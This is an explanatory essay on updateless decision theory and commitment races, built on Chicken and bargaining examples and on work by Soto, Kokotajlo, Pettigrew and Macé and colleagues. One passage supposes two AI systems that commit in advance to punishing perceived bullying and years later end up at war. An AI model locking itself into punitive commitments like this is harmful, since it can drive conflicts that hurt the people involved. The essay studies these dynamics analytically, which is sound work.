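A simpler approach is to ignore observations but not calculations. A commenter on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) favours this because such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would lose money in muggings over digits of pi, but the commenter expects these to be rare, and the agent could build a committed successor if it saw one coming. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between learning by calculation and learning by observation. The commenter answers that whatever arrives through the agent's input channel is observation, and whatever the agent works out internally is calculation. This seems right for an artificial agent with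 a clearly defined input channel. Soto also points out that the agent would have to choose its commitments before it had done much thinking, so it might choose badly. This objection is harder to answer, and it matters most when the agent is dealing with others who are also deciding what to commit to.

### Racing to commit

Two drivers, Alice and Bob, are heading straight at each other in a game of Chicken. Each can swerve or drive on:

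| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5 each | −1 for Alice, 0 for Bob |
| Alice drives on | 0 for Alice, −1 for Bob | −10 each |

If Alice visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, Bob's best response is to swerve, and Alice gets 0. Bob can do the same to her. Each therefore wants to commit before learning that the other has.

Let c be the probability that the other driver has already committed, and assume that a driver who holds back will have to swerve. Holding back is then worth −1 and committing is worth −10c, so each driver should commit if c is below 1/10. If both drivers think c is below 1/10, both throw out their steering wheels and crash.

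Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this danger is general among agents that care only about the consequences of their acts. Such agents give in to credible threats, whatever the history behind them, so whoever commits first can control the rest. An agent counts as first if it commits before it learns, or works out, what the other has committed to, even if the other committed earlier in time. Thinking hard about an opponent can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, because if it realises that its opponent won't back down, it will back down itself. This puts agents under pressure to commit early, when they know least.

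The problem remains even when agents mean well. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing the gains from an agreement. Years later they meet and end up locked in war. The essay also describes how its author resolved to be updateless on first learning of the idea, and is now glad to have been unable to make the resolution binding.

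Updateless agents may still have reason to race to commit, even though they don't have to throw out a steering wheel to be committed. They still have to choose a policy based on some earlier state of belief. If Alice's prior makes it likely that Bob will yield to a driver who never swerves, her best policy is never to swerve, whatever she later learns about him. If Bob's prior is similar, they crash without either having done anything to commit. Alice could adopt a policy of swerving if Bob is committed, but if Bob foresees this, he will make sure he is committed.

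In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky denies that updateless agents fear information. He treats learning as reacting to new information the way one's past self would have wanted, so a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but he thinks this leaves open when its *acts* should depend on what it learns. More dependence lets an agent avoid crashes but can also let others exploit it, and no rule can set the balance without relying on the agent's prior. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt conflicting policies.

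An agent can soften such clashes by resisting unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose two people must agree how to divide $10, and one demands $6 while the other thinks $5 is fair. If the second accepts with 80% probability, the demand earns the first only $4.80 on average, less than the $5 from an even split. Two people who sincerely disagree about what is fair will still settle on a division most of the time. But they will sometimes get nothing, and the policy works only if the other side's demands respond to it.

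### Revising a commitment

Alice might also have overlooked a possibility when she chose her policy. In Macé and colleagues' version of Chicken, a predictor replaces Bob, moves first and perfectly foresees how Alice will respond. A normal predictor drives on if it predicts that she will swerve, and swerves if it predicts that she will drive on. Alice therefore adopts a policy of always driving on, which she expects to be worth 0. Then she sees the predictor driving towards her, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be "crazy" and drive on whatever she does.

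This differs from learning that a coin landed tails, because Alice had given tails a probability beforehand and her policy could cover it. She had given no probability at all to crazy predictors. A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps to its original plan. An *open-minded* one asks what prior it should have had if it had been aware of the new possibility from the start, and switches to the best policy under that prior.

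If Alice should have given crazy predictors a probability of p, always driving on was worth −10p, and swerving when the predictor drives on was worth −1. She should swerve if p is above 1/10. With p at 1/2, the comparison is:

| Alice's response to a predictor that drives on | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | −10 | −5 |
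| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Open-minded Alice revises her prior to include the new hypothesis, but she is still updateless because she doesn't then update on what she has seen. If p is 0.05, driving on was worth −0.5, so she keeps to that policy and drives into a certain crash. A normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved, so the one coming towards her must be crazy.

The result therefore depends heavily on what p should have been, and there may be no single right answer. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, argues that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, requires the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses to stay the same. Alice had only one hypothesis about the predictor, so the rule allows her any value of p, and she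 could justify either swerving or driving on.

One objection to open-mindedness is that a commitment is worth less if the agent can revise it. A normal predictor that knows Alice is open-minded can drive on in order to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have made the predictor swerve and got 0. Macé and colleagues call this exploitation, and show that in general no agent can both rule it out and always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. As a compromise, they consider an agent that revises its policy only when doing so wouldn't make it exploitable. In this game, that agent drives on and crashes into any crazy predictor it meets.

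They prefer to accept the exploitation. If crazy predictors deserved a probability of 1/2, a fully aware Alice would have chosen to swerve from the start, and normal predictors would have exploited that too. By her revised prior, the commitment she gave up was worth −5, so she had no reason to keep it.

This reply is good if the new possibility deserved the weight she now gives it, but weaker if others can influence that weight. An agent that expects its opponents to be open-minded has a reason to act in ways they never imagined, hoping they will revise their priors and give in. Several such agents could end up in another race. Open-minded Alice is protected only if she can keep how alarming this predictor looks from affecting her judgment of how likely crazy predictors were.

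Macé and colleagues allow that an open-minded agent might sometimes do better to make itself closed-minded. It might expect to acquire beliefs it wouldn't now endorse, or find that thinking about new possibilities takes too many resources. Other agents might also find a fixed policy easier to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment. Alice would then have to decide when to stop revising, using the possibilities that had occurred to her by then.
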